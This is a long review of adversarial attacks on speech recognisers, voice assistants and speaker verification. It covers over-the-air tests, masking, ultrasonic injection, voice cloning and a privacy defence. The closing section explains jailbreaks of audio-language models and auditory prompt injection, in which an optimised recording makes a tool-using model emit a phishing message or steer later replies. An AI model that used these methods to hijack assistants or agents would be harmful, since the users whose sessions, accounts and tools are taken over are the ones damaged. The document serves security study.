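Both *CommanderSong* and *IMPERIO* attacked Kaldi, an open toolkit that combines a neural network with an older method of searching for the most likely word sequence. Carlini and colleagues, who also attacked Sphinx, had made commands for Google's recogniser without any access to the model. They reduced a spoken command to the kind of features recognisers use, rebuilt a sound from those features alone, and adjusted the process until they could no longer understand the command but a phone still accepted it.

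| Test | Recogniser | Room and distance | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, no access to the model | Google's, on a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6 | Conference room, 12 × 6 m; about 3 m | 40 for each command | "OK Google" 95%, "turn on airplane mode" 45%, "call 911" 40% |
| Carlini and colleagues, full access | CMU Sphinx | Large, quiet room; 0.5 m | 100 plays of one command | 82% |
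| Yuan and colleagues | Kaldi, with an iPhone 6S as microphone | Meeting room, 16 × 8 m; 1.5 m | Two commands on three loudspeakers | 60 to 96% of words |
| Schönherr and colleagues | Kaldi | Laboratory, 8 × 7 m; about 3 m | 20 sounds per setting, five plays each | 0 to 5 of the 20 sounds |

The last column contains three different measures. Carlini and colleagues counted successful plays. Yuan and colleagues counted correct words, so a command can score 90% and still fail. One of their two commands was a phone call to a nine-digit number, which fails if a single digit is wrong. Schönherr and colleagues discarded sounds too distorted to play, then counted how many of the rest produced a perfect transcript.

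The phones in the first test recognised ordinary speech 85% of the time and the hidden commands 60% of the time under the same conditions. The 60% rate is respectable for an attack made without access to the model's parameters, although the recogniser dated from 2016.

Yuan and colleagues' songs needed a much stronger perturbation to work through loudspeakers. It had about 70% of the song's power, compared with at most 4% when the songs were fed to Kaldi as files. Some of the songs also worked on a phone app from the Chinese company iFLYTEK, whose recogniser had not been used in the optimisation. The app transcribed "open the door" from a YouTube video up to half a metre away and from a radio tuned to the researchers' own FM transmission, but it never transcribed "airplane mode on".

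*IMPERIO*'s best result was 5 working sounds out of 20, at a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds. At 0.65 seconds, 2 out of 20 worked, and only in the version with the longest modelled echo. In a lecture room, a meeting room and an office, one or two sounds worked when nothing stood between the loudspeaker and the microphone. No sounds worked in the lecture room or meeting room when the loudspeaker was under a table, but one worked in the office from outside the open door.

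Schönherr and colleagues reply that an attacker needs only one good sound and can make a batch and keep the best. That is fair for a sound that will play to thousands of people in a video, but the attacker would have to find the good one by testing in real rooms against the right recogniser. They also report that sounds made for rooms in general "clearly" outperformed sounds adapted to the laboratory. The average word error rates support this, but each approach produced the same number of complete successes, six across speech, music and birdsong. Knowing the room seems to have given little advantage, which still helps an attacker who doesn't know it.

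### Playback tests in 2025 and 2026

Attacks that only garble a transcript survive playback much better than attacks that make the system produce a chosen one. Liao and colleagues played their resynthesised speech through a loudspeaker indoors and re-recorded it on smartphones. For 100 utterances by three speakers, the word error rate was 78% with the attack and 7% when they played and re-recorded the clean speech. The 78% includes any errors caused by the room. The phone faced the loudspeaker and the volume stayed the same throughout. Liao and colleagues call the test an initial validation.

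Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, tried the harder task of making wav2vec 2.0 output a chosen phrase exactly. Protopopov optimised the audio across more than 700 simulated rooms at once, filtered out frequencies that ordinary speakers and microphones handle badly, and randomly shifted the sound in time, because a recogniser may cut a live recording into windows at different points. Protopopov then played each file ten times from a small portable speaker to a laptop's microphone. The best file worked four times, while files made without the simulated rooms never worked.

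The 40% success rate also shows how much the simulated rooms differed from a real one. The program made the perturbation harder to hear in stages, and moved to the next stage only when the transcript was right in all of the more than 700 simulated rooms. The resulting audio still failed 60% of the time in a real room.

Protopopov was surprised to find that the files with the less audible perturbation also worked more often. With all the other steps in place, the success rate rose from 0% to 40%. But the file that reached 40% was optimised for 11.5 hours and the other for one hour, so the extra computing time may explain the improvement. The 40% figure also comes from only ten plays of one file.

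*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a much larger set of recordings, made from 10,300 utterances by 103 speakers. The attacks target speaker verification, and the recordings were made in a soundproof studio with the microphone 0.3 metres from the loudspeaker. The quiet studio helps isolate the effect of three loudspeakers and three recording devices of different quality, but it poorly represents the conditions in a room such as a kitchen.

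The newer tests don't show steady progress since 2020. They use different recognisers and distances, and two of the three don't try to make the recogniser transcribe a sentence chosen by the attacker.

### Hiding a perturbation under a louder sound

A louder perturbation carries better through the air but is easier to notice. Auditory masking, in which a loud sound hides a fainter one close to it in frequency and time, partly solves this problem. For example, a strong tone at 1,000 hertz can make a faint one at 1,100 hertz inaudible. MP3 compression calculates which sounds will be masked and discards them. An attacker can use the same calculation to find where added sound will be hard to hear.

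Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, took the hearing thresholds from MP3 compression and applied them to Kaldi, which they believed Amazon's Echo also used, after partly reverse-engineering its firmware. For every moment t and frequency band k, they required

D(t, k) ≤ H(t, k) + λ,

where D is the level of the perturbation, H the level below which the original recording masks it, and λ an allowance in decibels. During the optimisation they shrank the gradient wherever the perturbation came close to the limit.

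The attacks worked much better when the perturbations were allowed to exceed the threshold of hearing. With speech as the carrier, the word error rate against the target phrase was 7% when they could exceed it by 50 decibels, 36% at 20 decibels and 138% with no allowance, although some individual sounds still worked with none. The sounds that worked reliably were therefore not entirely below the threshold of hearing. Music hid the perturbations better than speech did.

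Qin and colleagues made the threshold part of the loss instead:

loss = ℓ_net + α · average over k of max(p_δ(k) − θ(k), 0).

Here ℓ_net measures how far the output is from the target phrase, p_δ(k) is the perturbation's level at frequency k, and θ(k) is the masking threshold of the original recording. Sound below the threshold adds nothing to the loss, however much energy it has, and sound above it adds more the further it exceeds the threshold. Minimising both parts of the loss from the start proved difficult, so Qin and colleagues first found a small perturbation that fooled Lingvo and then moved its energy to where the recording would mask it. The program raised α when the attack worked and lowered it when the attack failed.

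Both groups fed these sounds to the recogniser as files. In *IMPERIO*'s tests in a room, the hearing limits eliminated most of the successes. The two versions with shorter modelled echoes fell from 5 working sounds out of 20 to none, while the version with the longest stayed at 2. Qin and colleagues saw the same trade-off in simulation, where raising the cap on the perturbation made it more robust but also easier to hear.

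The defence Dompteur is also based on masking. Before recognition, it discards the parts of a sound that people can't hear, because a recogniser has little need for them. An attacker can also make audible changes that sound innocent, as AudioHijack does with perturbations that resemble reverberation.

### What listeners noticed and what they understood

Researchers have asked listeners whether something sounds odd and whether they can make out the command. With most of these attacks, listeners usually notice something odd but can't make out the command.

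Carlini and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write down what they heard. The workers could replay the sounds and earned a bonus for each correct answer. When the commands had been made without access to the model, workers understood "OK Google" 22% of the time and "turn on airplane mode" 24% of the time. The researchers had thought their hidden version of "call 911" was unintelligible, but workers understood it 94% of the time, more often than the normal recording (87%). The researchers were poor judges of the sound because they knew which command it contained. They also suspected that their American listeners recognized the phrase because it was so familiar.

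Only one of 377 transcriptions of the Sphinx commands had the right meaning, and three-quarters shared no word with the command. In another test, Carlini and colleagues put a hidden command between two phrases spoken by a person. The listeners certainly heard it, but most seem to have taken it for noise, since only 24% tried to transcribe it.

Yuan and colleagues recruited 204 people on the same marketplace and asked whether anything in 26 altered songs sounded abnormal. Listeners who said yes had to say whether they heard noise or words that weren't in the lyrics, and write down any such words. For songs meant to reach the recogniser as files, the share of answers reporting something abnormal ranged from 15% for soft music to 28% for rock. For songs meant to be played through loudspeakers, it averaged 65%. Most of those who reported noise blamed the speaker or the radio, and only 2.2% blamed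 the song. Nobody identified any words of a command.

This supports the claim that listeners can't understand the commands, but not the paper's description of songs that control a device "without being noticed". The listeners' effort is also in doubt. Twenty-six clips of about 20 seconds add up to nearly nine minutes, yet the paper gives five to six minutes for the whole survey, for which each person received 30 cents.

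The masked files hid the attack from listeners better. Schönherr and colleagues' listeners transcribed the original speech in the 2018 recordings as accurately as in the unaltered versions, and none made out the hidden text. In a second test, listeners rated the sound quality much higher when the attack used hearing thresholds. Qin and colleagues also used a listening study to support their claim that their sounds were effectively imperceptible. Protopopov's sounds had to work when played in a real room, and people still heard them as noise.

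Knowing the command changes what people hear. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) leave the text of their commands off the demonstration page for *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* because a listener who has read it will understand the sound at once. Schönherr and colleagues report the same weakness in Devil's Whisper, an attack on commercial assistants. A victim wouldn't normally know the text, so this is a bigger problem for anyone judging a demonstration than for an attacker.

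All the listeners in these marketplace tests were told to pay attention. Someone cooking with the radio on would probably notice less, though they might hear the assistant answer.

### Commands carried on ultrasound

The 2016 researchers tested two phones and Sphinx, using commands that people could easily hear. Android Police (2018) wrongly reported that they had sent "unheard" commands to devices such as Google Home and Amazon Echo. That description fits a different family of attacks, which transmit ordinary spoken commands on ultrasound.

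Gong and Poellabauer (2018), in *An Overview of Vulnerabilities of Voice Controlled Systems*, class these as attacks on hardware. A microphone should produce a voltage proportional to the sound pressure, but a real one adds a small amount of the square:

output = A·S + B·S².

The attacker sends S = (1 + v)·cos(2πft), where v is a recorded or synthesised voice command and f is a frequency too high to hear. Squaring the cosine gives a constant part and a part at twice the frequency. The microphone's filter removes everything at f and above, which leaves

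(B/2)·(1 + 2v + v²).

The constant carries no sound, and v² is small when v is small, so the microphone records mostly the command v, as it would normal speech, even though the original signal was inaudible.

The recogniser then transcribes the command correctly, so the attacker needs no gradients, queries or knowledge of the model. Making the recogniser more accurate or training it to resist adversarial examples does not protect against the attack. The obstacles to the attack are physical. DolphinAttack, the best-known version, needed a signal source, an amplifier and an ultrasonic transducer, and reached at most 175 centimetres, according to Gong and Poellabauer. Yuan and colleagues thought better microphones could eliminate the attack, and mentioned that the iPhone 6 Plus already suppressed such signals.

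Phones remained vulnerable to ultrasonic commands. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sent them through a table to six phones, including Samsung's S24 and Huawei's Mate X6. The signal came from a vibrating element fixed under the table instead of a loudspeaker, so objects on the table barely interfered with it. The same objects blocked DolphinAttack, which sends its signal through the air, and larger objects blocked it more.

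Solids distort the signal because different frequencies travel through them at different speeds, so the parts of a word arrive at different times. Liu and colleagues approximate the speed as proportional to the square root of frequency, which means that a component at four times the frequency travels twice as fast. To compensate, their system estimates the distance to the phone from the sound of someone putting it down, then uses a neural speech synthesiser to produce a command with the opposite distortion. The synthesiser also clones the owner's voice to get past speaker verification. The attack relies heavily on AI, but doesn't use it to search for errors in the speech recogniser.

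The median success rate for waking the assistant was at least 89.8% on all six phones, compared with at most 74% for SurfingAttack, an earlier attack through tables. For commands such as "turn on camera", it was at least 82.8%. Every attempt succeeded at distances up to 55 centimetres. The distance at which half the attempts still worked ranged from 113 centimetres on fibreboard to 158 on wood. In tests on an iPhone 13 at 50 centimetres, rising background noise cut the success rate from 100% to 82%. Liu and colleagues had trained the synthesiser on recordings from the same table materials, so the attack might work less well on a table made of something else. An attacker also has to place the equipment under the victim's table and obtain a sample of the victim's voice beforehand.

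### A signal that blocks ultrasonic commands

Liu and colleagues' defence is itself a universal perturbation. They optimised a sound against a speech recogniser until it caused errors in more than 70% of the characters in a transcript, and they varied the timing and frequency of the attack at random during training, much as *IMPERIO* varied the room. The phone's own speaker plays this perturbation continuously at around 18,000 hertz, where it has almost no effect on the recognition of ordinary speech. When an ultrasonic command arrives, the two signals mix in the microphone, and the same squaring that recovers the command also shifts the perturbation down in frequency so that it overlaps the command.

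The signal blocked more than 98% of attempts by SUAD, SurfingAttack and DolphinAttack when the attacker was 50 centimetres away. Liu and colleagues played ordinary wake-up commands 100 times during the attacks and found no interference. Earlier defences typically detected an attack and then warned the user or switched off the microphone, but the command might already have run by then.

These results are promising, but the attacks made no attempt to get around the defence. The equation for the microphone also suggests a limit, because mixing two high frequencies produces sound at the difference between them. An attack far enough above 18,000 hertz should therefore leave the perturbation outside the band that recognisers use. Liu and colleagues nevertheless report blocking more than 98% of attacks at every frequency they tried. They call the blocking signal inaudible, but 18,000 hertz is within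 the range of human hearing, and some children and young adults would hear a constant whistle from the phone.

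## Tests on commercial assistants and voice-login systems

Apple, Amazon and Google don't publish the parameters of the recognisers in their assistants, so an attacker has to either craft audio on a substitute model and rely on it also working on the real system, or query the real system repeatedly. Devil's Whisper, the best-known attack on commercial assistants, uses both methods.

### What it costs to attack a hidden model

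If a system returns a score f(x) for the phrase the attacker wants, the attacker can estimate the gradient from differences between scores. For sample i of the recording, the slope is roughly

[f(x + h·uᵢ) − f(x)] / h,

where uᵢ changes only that sample and h is a small step. One second of sound has 16,000 samples, so a single step of the optimisation would take 16,001 queries. Attackers save queries by changing many samples at once in random directions, which gives a rougher estimate. The totals are still large. A comparison in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) lists two score-based attacks that took about 300,000 queries each, one of which succeeded less than 40% of the time.

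Many services return only a transcript. To attack them, an attacker can start with a sound that the system already transcribes as the command, such as a spoken command mixed into music, and move it towards the plain music in small steps, keeping each step only if the system still transcribes the command. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks* introduced Occam, an attack that needs only a system's final decision, such as a transcript. Occam succeeded every time against speech and speaker recognition services from six companies, at a mean signal-to-noise ratio of 14.23 decibels, which means the original sound had about 26 times the power of the perturbation. Wang and colleagues say the attack takes up to 30,000 queries.

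Query fees are probably a minor obstacle to such attacks, even though the attacks have been called costly. If a service charged two cents a minute and each query lasted five seconds, 30,000 queries would cost $50 and 300,000 would cost $500. Rate limits and the risk of being noticed matter more. Attackers who train a substitute model can send fewer queries, and those queries can be ordinary speech. If they rely only on a published model, they send no queries, and the provider sees nothing until the sound plays.

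### Devil's Whisper

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Devil's Whisper*, began with transfer alone. They made sounds on ASpIRE, the open Kaldi model behind CommanderSong, and Google's transcription service picked out only fragments such as "Hey Google". To make the sounds depend less on one model, they let the gradient build up over successive steps:

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇J / |∇J|,

where J is the loss, |∇J| the total size of its gradient and μ the share of the earlier gradient that carries over. Directions that recur from step to step accumulate, while those that appear only once fade. This helped, but not enough to control most devices.

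Chen and colleagues then trained a smaller model to imitate each company's service on ten commands. They synthesised the commands in 14 voices, varied the speed and background noise, and kept the versions that the service still transcribed correctly. Services differ in which distorted recordings they can transcribe, so the recordings kept for each service contain information about that service. For Google, this took about 1,500 queries of 25 seconds, or roughly ten hours of sound, and left 4.6 hours for training. They added about seven hours of ordinary speech to keep the model from fitting the ten commands too closely.

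The optimisation alternated between ASpIRE and the imitation. ASpIRE supplied the general acoustic shape of a command, and the imitation adjusted it to the service. In one run against Amazon Transcribe with the target "clear notification", the service first produced "I don't", then "notification", and finally the whole phrase. The program also submitted some unfinished sounds to the service to check whether they worked yet, so the whole attack used more than the 1,500 queries.

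The commands were hidden in clips of soft and popular songs. When the clips were submitted as audio files, Microsoft's service, IBM's and both Google models tested recognised all ten commands, but Amazon Transcribe recognised only four. Sounds made with ASpIRE alone worked for all ten commands on Google's model for phone calls and for none on its model for short commands, so even two recognisers from one company can respond very differently to the same attack.

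Chen and colleagues then played the songs to devices in two small meeting rooms in October 2019. They played the music at 65 to 75 decibels, about as loud as conversation or music in a living room, with the loudspeaker usually 5 to 50 centimetres from the device. One sound worked on an Amazon Echo from two metres.

| Device | Commands that worked, ASpIRE alone | Commands that worked, full attack | Successful plays, full attack |
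|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 40% |
| Google Home | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 69% |
| Microsoft Cortana | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 49% |
| Amazon Echo | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 59% |

The last column combines the counts for individual commands, each played 30 times, and leaves out the one that failed on Google Home. It gives a better idea of the risk than the 98% success rate in the paper's abstract. The 98% figure counts a command as successful if some sound triggered it at least twice in up to 30 plays, and it includes a test in which Chen and colleagues recorded the sounds on a phone and passed them to IBM's service. "Echo, what is the weather?" worked on all 30 plays, but "set an alarm on 8 am" worked on only 4 of 30 with Google Assistant. "Open my door" also worked on the Echo, and "call 911" worked on both Google products.

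A simpler attack is to mix a spoken command into a song, which Chen and colleagues tried with eight commands. When the spoken command was as faint as the Devil's Whisper perturbation, seven of the eight never worked. When it was loud enough to work about as often as Devil's Whisper, 43% of 70 listeners recognised more than half of its words on first hearing, and 65% did on second hearing. For Devil's Whisper, the figures were zero and 1.4%. Still, two-thirds of answers about the Devil's Whisper songs reported noise, and another 16% reported somebody talking.

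Apple offered no public transcription service to imitate, so Chen and colleagues tested sounds made for other products on Siri after it had been activated. Seven commands worked in January 2019, but none worked by July. Ordinary speech mixed with songs had also largely stopped working, with only one success in eight. They suspected that Apple had changed Siri to ignore speech over music. If so, a fairly simple update had defeated the attack without retraining the recogniser to resist adversarial examples.

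### Later tests on the same products

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks* also describes NI-Occam, an attack that sends no queries to the target. When played aloud, its sounds fooled Siri, Cortana, Google Assistant, an iFLYTEK assistant and the Echo 52% of the time on average, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 9.65 decibels.

Wang and colleagues' tests, published in late 2023, suggest the opposite. They ran older attacks against transcription services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, then played them through a loudspeaker to Siri, Google Home, the Echo, Bixby and Cortana. They tried ten sounds on each target, for a total of 30 tests on the services and 50 on the devices.

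| Attack | Successes on services, out of 30 | Successes on devices, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden voice commands (2016) | 28 | 4 |
| Short stretches of speech played backwards (2019) | 27 | 7 |
| Devil's Whisper | 22 | 0 |
| SMACK, which alters the rhythm and intonation of speech | 9 | 8 |

Devil's Whisper still fooled the Google and Microsoft services every time but no longer controlled any device. The devices did recognize a plainly spoken command at the same power in the same music, so the music was not what stopped the attack. Wang and colleagues suspect that the devices' preprocessing removes the perturbation.

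Their experiment with white noise suggests a further reason. They played recordings of the owner's wake phrase with the noise at different levels. When the voice was only 5 decibels above the noise, Google's assistant woke 70% of the time, Siri 20% and Bixby never. A transcription service has to try to transcribe any file a customer uploads, but an assistant that reacted to every unclear sound would be a nuisance. Caution about noisy speech therefore also protects against attacks, though it makes an assistant harder to wake in a noisy kitchen. Testing an attack on a company's transcription service can therefore seriously overstate the risk to its smart speaker.

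SMACK did best on the devices because its output is clear speech. It can only cause mistakes that sound like what the person says, such as "an iPhone is coming" for "typhoon is coming", and anyone nearby can hear the audio.

The fall from 98% to zero for Devil's Whisper may be exaggerated. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 30 plays of each sound. Wang and colleagues say they generated their versions by estimating gradients, while the original attack used a model trained to imitate each service, so they may not have tested quite the same attack. Microsoft has since retired Cortana, and Google and Amazon have been moving users to assistants built on large language models, so little can be inferred from either set of tests about the assistants of 2026.

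### Why sounds transfer less well than pictures

Chen and colleagues also tested an imitation model without ASpIRE. They used 5,100 queries to build a larger imitation of Google's short-command model, but only one of four commands transferred to the real one. Earlier attacks on image services from Google, Amazon and MetaMind had reached success rates of over 90% with 800 queries. The comparison is a little unfair because those attacks used simple pictures, such as handwritten digits, but the gap is wide. It fits Abdullah and colleagues' finding that attacks rarely transferred even between nearly identical speech recognisers.

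Part of the explanation must be the length of the output. Suppose each letter of a 20-letter command has an independent 90% chance of surviving transfer to another model. The whole command then survives with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, while an image attack that needs only one label would still have a 90% chance. Real letters aren't independent, and a recogniser that favours likely phrases can correct some errors, but a whole command is plainly harder to transfer than a single label.

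Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, found six factors that affect whether targeted attacks transfer. Four are the input type, the output type, the vocabulary size and the length of the output sequence. The other two are parts of the recogniser: the hand-designed step that condenses sound into features, and the recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next.

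*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes the emphasis on similarity between models. It suggests that the earlier adversarial examples may have failed to transfer because the optimisation had fitted them too closely to DeepSpeech. CommanderSong, which added random noise during the optimisation, transferred from Kaldi to iFLYTEK's quite different recogniser. The two explanations are compatible. A long target phrase makes transfer difficult, and a perturbation that depends on fine details of one model makes it harder still, though the attacker can control only the second problem.

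Newer recognisers may be easier targets. Many are first trained on large amounts of speech without transcripts (self-supervised pretraining), then on a smaller transcribed set. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) reports that audio crafted to make one such model output a chosen transcript can also work on others, and concludes that modern architectures are "uniquely vulnerable". If so, the failures with DeepSpeech are weak evidence about the recognisers that replaced it. The gap between research models and commercial services has narrowed further with audio-language models, since AudioHijack's sounds worked on both.

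*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) describes ZQ-Attack, a newer way to use substitute models. It optimises a sound against several kinds of recogniser at once, much as *IMPERIO* used many simulated rooms. The attack needs no queries to the target system, but it takes a lot of computing. In *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) still say that most existing attacks transfer poorly because attackers optimise them on a single model.

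### Using the same technique for privacy

Preventing a recogniser from transcribing speech correctly is easier than making it produce a chosen transcript, because any wrong transcript will do. *Whispering Under the Eaves* applies this to protecting phone calls from an eavesdropper who collects them in bulk and transcribes them automatically. The speaker doesn't know which recogniser the eavesdropper uses and can't query it, so the protection must rely entirely on transfer from other recognisers. It must also work on any sentence, with no time to optimise.

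The paper's system, AudioShield, uses a universal perturbation but doesn't add it to the waveform. An encoder E turns the speech into a compact numerical description, and a decoder D turns the description back into sound. The perturbation δ goes in between:

x′ = D(E(x) + δ), with no element of δ larger than τ.

The decoder has learned to produce speech, so the result sounds more like an altered voice than like speech under hiss. The researchers optimised δ so that DeepSpeech2, an open recogniser, would output "open the door" whatever the speaker said. They expected other recognisers only to get the sentence wrong, not to output the same phrase. A second term in the loss pulled δ towards the encoder's description of a synthetic voice saying the target phrase. This term raised the success rate on the Chinese services, iFLYTEK and Alibaba, from 55% to about 80%, presumably because every recogniser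 relies on features of real speech.

They tested 2,000 short recordings and counted a recording as protected if at least half the characters in the transcript were wrong.

| Recogniser | Recordings protected |
|---|---|
| Google | 91% |
| Amazon | 78% |
| iFLYTEK | 80% |
| Alibaba | 81% |
| Qwen-Audio (audio-language model) | 77% |
| MooER (recogniser built on a language model) | 80% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 85% |

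For example, iFLYTEK's service turned "they have shown a great desire and attitude" into "all right so". Using "open the door" as the target phrase makes these figures look somewhat better than is typical. Across ten target phrases, the average on iFLYTEK was 71%, ranging from 56% to 82%. On three of them, one of two older methods did better.

In a live test, a laptop picked up speech from a loudspeaker half a metre away and altered it before sending it on. The services failed to transcribe 35 of 40 recordings adequately, and the processing added a delay of 0.41 seconds, which is noticeable in conversation. When recordings were played aloud to assistants at 50 centimetres, Siri got 8 of 10 wrong, Google Assistant 5 and Alexa 3, counting the best of three plays.

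The protected speech must remain usable for the person at the other end. Forty-nine listeners rated its sound quality 2.9 out of 5, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 for three earlier methods. That is a clear improvement but still mediocre, and the rating doesn't establish that listeners understood every word.

Smoothing the sound or lowering its sampling rate did not help the eavesdropper, and more than 74% of recordings stayed protected on every service. Passing the speech through an encoder and decoder again made it unintelligible to people too. These countermeasures all process or inspect the sound, but an eavesdropper could instead train a recogniser on speech protected with a copy of AudioShield, which seems the more serious threat. An eavesdropper can also keep a recording and try later recognisers on it, so the protection has to withstand every one of them, whereas an attacker's command only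 has to work once.

### How speaker verification turns a voice into a score

Devil's Whisper changes the words a system hears, but some systems also check whose voice it is. Most modern speaker verification uses a neural network that reduces a recording to a vector, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Training places recordings of one person close together and recordings of different people far apart. When a customer enrols, the system stores the vector e. At login it computes a vector v from the new recording and accepts the speaker if

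(e · v) / (|e| |v|) ≥ θ,

where θ is the threshold. The left side is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Wang and colleagues used the open SpeechBrain toolkit with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.25, which corresponds to an angle of about 75.5 degrees between two voice vectors. If a stranger's voice scores 0.10, its vector is about 84 degrees from the owner's, so a perturbation has to turn it by less than nine degrees for the system to accept the stranger. The altered audio need not sound like the owner. Raising the threshold makes the attack harder but locks out more owners who have a cold or a poor connection.

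To fool a speaker-recognition system, an attacker with closed-model access has to raise one score above a threshold. This is a simpler target than the sentence an attacker needs from a speech-recognition system, but the system may hide both the score and the threshold. *Who is Real Bob?* (2021) introduced FakeBob, which estimates the threshold from the system's scores and decisions, then alters a recording until its score is high enough. SirenAttack, another attack on speaker recognition, takes about 7,500 queries according to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks*.

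The only feedback from phone assistants is whether they wake, so Wang and colleagues had to rely on transfer, testing FakeBob on them with sounds made for two older kinds of model. Against those older models, the sounds worked every time when supplied as files, at about 20 decibels. Played aloud, with a perturbation about as strong as the voice, they failed in every test on SpeechBrain, Google's assistant, Siri and Bixby. The white-noise experiment showed that the attack had almost no chance against Siri or Bixby, because a perturbation loud enough to survive the room makes the wake phrase too noisy for them to respond, even if the verification model would accept the voice.

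The phones also use text-dependent verification, which checks how a person says a particular phrase, whereas SpeechBrain compares voices regardless of the words. With a fixed phrase, the system can learn the owner's timing and emphasis, and an attacker has to match both the phrase and the voice.

*Pushing the Practicality of Black-Box Audio Attacks against Speaker Recognition Models* reports over-the-air success rates of 47.9% to 58.3% against Apple's HomePod, the Echo and Google Home, with attacks that were also transferred from a substitute model. FakeBob's 0% success rate is therefore evidence only against one older attack on phones, and a better substitute model may well change the result.

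### Cloned voices

A cloned voice avoids most of these difficulties. The speech is clean, so the device can recognise the wake phrase, and the attacker needs only recordings of the owner.

Wang and colleagues cloned the voices of ten volunteers with two research systems and two commercial services. Each commercial service offered an instant mode, which works from one short sample, and a high-quality mode, which trains on many samples. Every method got past SpeechBrain's speaker verification, and the high-quality voices scored above 0.5, when the threshold was 0.25. Siri and Bixby rejected every voice from the research systems and the instant modes, and even the best method failed in at least half of its attempts against these assistants.

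Wang and colleagues describe this as exceptional robustness. That fits the low-effort clones, but although at least half of the better ones failed, some succeeded, and a login that admits even a fifth of good forgeries is weak if the attacker can try again. The main protection was the effort required, since the high-quality mode needed more than 20 samples with set wording. That would deter someone who has a single voicemail greeting more than it would a former partner or colleague who has hours of recordings. The Echo was less secure because it woke to anyone who said "Alexa" and checked the voice only for private matters such as email and purchases.

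When a bank identifies callers by voice, an attacker is alone on the line with the software, so no bystander has to be fooled, and no wake-word detector discards noisy sound. A telephone line also carries a narrower band of frequencies than a phone's microphone, which may hide traces of synthesis. Journalists have tested these systems on their own accounts, and in 2023 Joseph Cox, a reporter at Vice, got into his Lloyds Bank account with a cloned voice. His success shows that the check could fail, but not how often, and he had unlimited access to his own voice and personal details. The damage a thief could do depends on which account functions the voice check unlocks.

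The obvious remedy is to detect clones, but a detector must also let genuine customers through. Void, a lightweight detector that looks for the spectral traces of a loudspeaker, accepted 18% of cloned voices according to Wang and colleagues' table of results, although their text gives 10%. It also rejected 23% of live human speech. If one login in a thousand were a clone, Void would have about a four-in-five chance of catching it and would turn away about 230 genuine customers. A bank could send those customers to a human agent or ask for a second proof of identity, but it would then rely on that second check for nearly a quarter of its callers. Requiring stronger evidence before calling a voice fake would turn away fewer customers but let more clones through.

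## Attacks on audio-language models that can use tools

Siri and a bank's voice-login system are designed only for a person speaking to them. An audio-language model also accepts recordings to process, and if it has tools, its answer can start a web search, a download or an email.

### One sequence for requests and recordings

Suppose someone gives a voice agent a recorded meeting and types "summarise this". The model converts the request into a row of vectors, converts the recording into another, and joins the two. In slightly simplified notation from Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, it computes

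reply = M(T(request) ⊕ A(recording)),

where T and A are the encoders for text and sound, ⊕ means "followed by", and M is the language model, which writes the reply one token at a time. The model should obey the request and only summarise the recording, but nothing in the joined sequence enforces that difference. The model has to learn it from examples. In a voice chat the request is itself sound, and one clip can hold both a spoken request and the material it refers to.

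To use a tool, the model writes a short structured request in its reply, naming the tool and giving details such as a web address. A program outside the model reads the request and carries it out, so an attacker who can dictate the reply can operate the tools. An agent can also use the result of one call in the next, for example by listing the user's appointments and then emailing the list to someone.

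AudioHijack (Chen et al.) describes several ways for a stranger's recording to reach such a model. A user may upload a song or a video. In an online meeting, an AI assistant may process everything the participants say, including the attacker. Some agents also fetch media from web pages and messages by themselves, so the user may not know that the recording exists.

### Users who attack the rules, and outsiders who attack the user

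Most earlier attacks on audio-language models were jailbreaks, with the user as the attacker. Some researchers read a written jailbreak aloud. Others altered the sound of a forbidden question until the model answered some version of it, or optimised a perturbation that made the model begin its answer by agreeing. The last method works much like the attacks on Whisper, but its target is a cooperative opening rather than a false transcript. Jailbreakers control everything the model receives and don't need to hide the attack from anyone, so their success is poor evidence about the danger to other people's sessions.

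In auditory prompt injection, the user is the victim and the attacker controls only one recording. Training a model to refuse harmful questions gives little protection, because the action the attacker wants may be ordinary. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still email a calendar if it takes the instruction to be the user's own.

### The first instructions hidden in recordings

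Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this in 2023 on two open chatbots, LLaVA, which accepts images, and PandaGPT, which accepts images and sound. Earlier work on prompt injection had concentrated on systems that read web pages or email, but Bagdasaryan's team pointed out that a chatbot with no outside connection is also exposed. A user may receive an audio clip by email and give it to the chatbot.

Their first two ideas failed. Adding the instruction to the input, as speech in a recording or text in a picture, did not work on either chatbot. They then considered altering a sound until its vector matched that of a written instruction, but the encoders for sound and text come from different models and don't place their outputs close together. PandaGPT's sound encoder also compresses a whole recording into one vector, the size the language model uses for a single token, which leaves little room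 for a sentence. Even a perfect match would have erased the original sound, so the chatbot could not have answered questions about it.

They succeeded by working backwards from the reply. For a recording x and a reply y* of the attacker's choice, their program looked for the perturbation δ that minimises

L( M(T(request) ⊕ A(x + δ)), y* ).

The loss L measures how unlikely each token of y* is as the model's output, given the tokens before it. In one example, a user asked PandaGPT to describe a sound and received a phishing message.

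Bagdasaryan and colleagues also used the first reply to steer later ones. A chatbot rereads the conversation before each answer. If the sound makes it open with a promise w to follow some instruction, then its input for the user's second message is

request₁ ⊕ recording ⊕ w ⊕ request₂.

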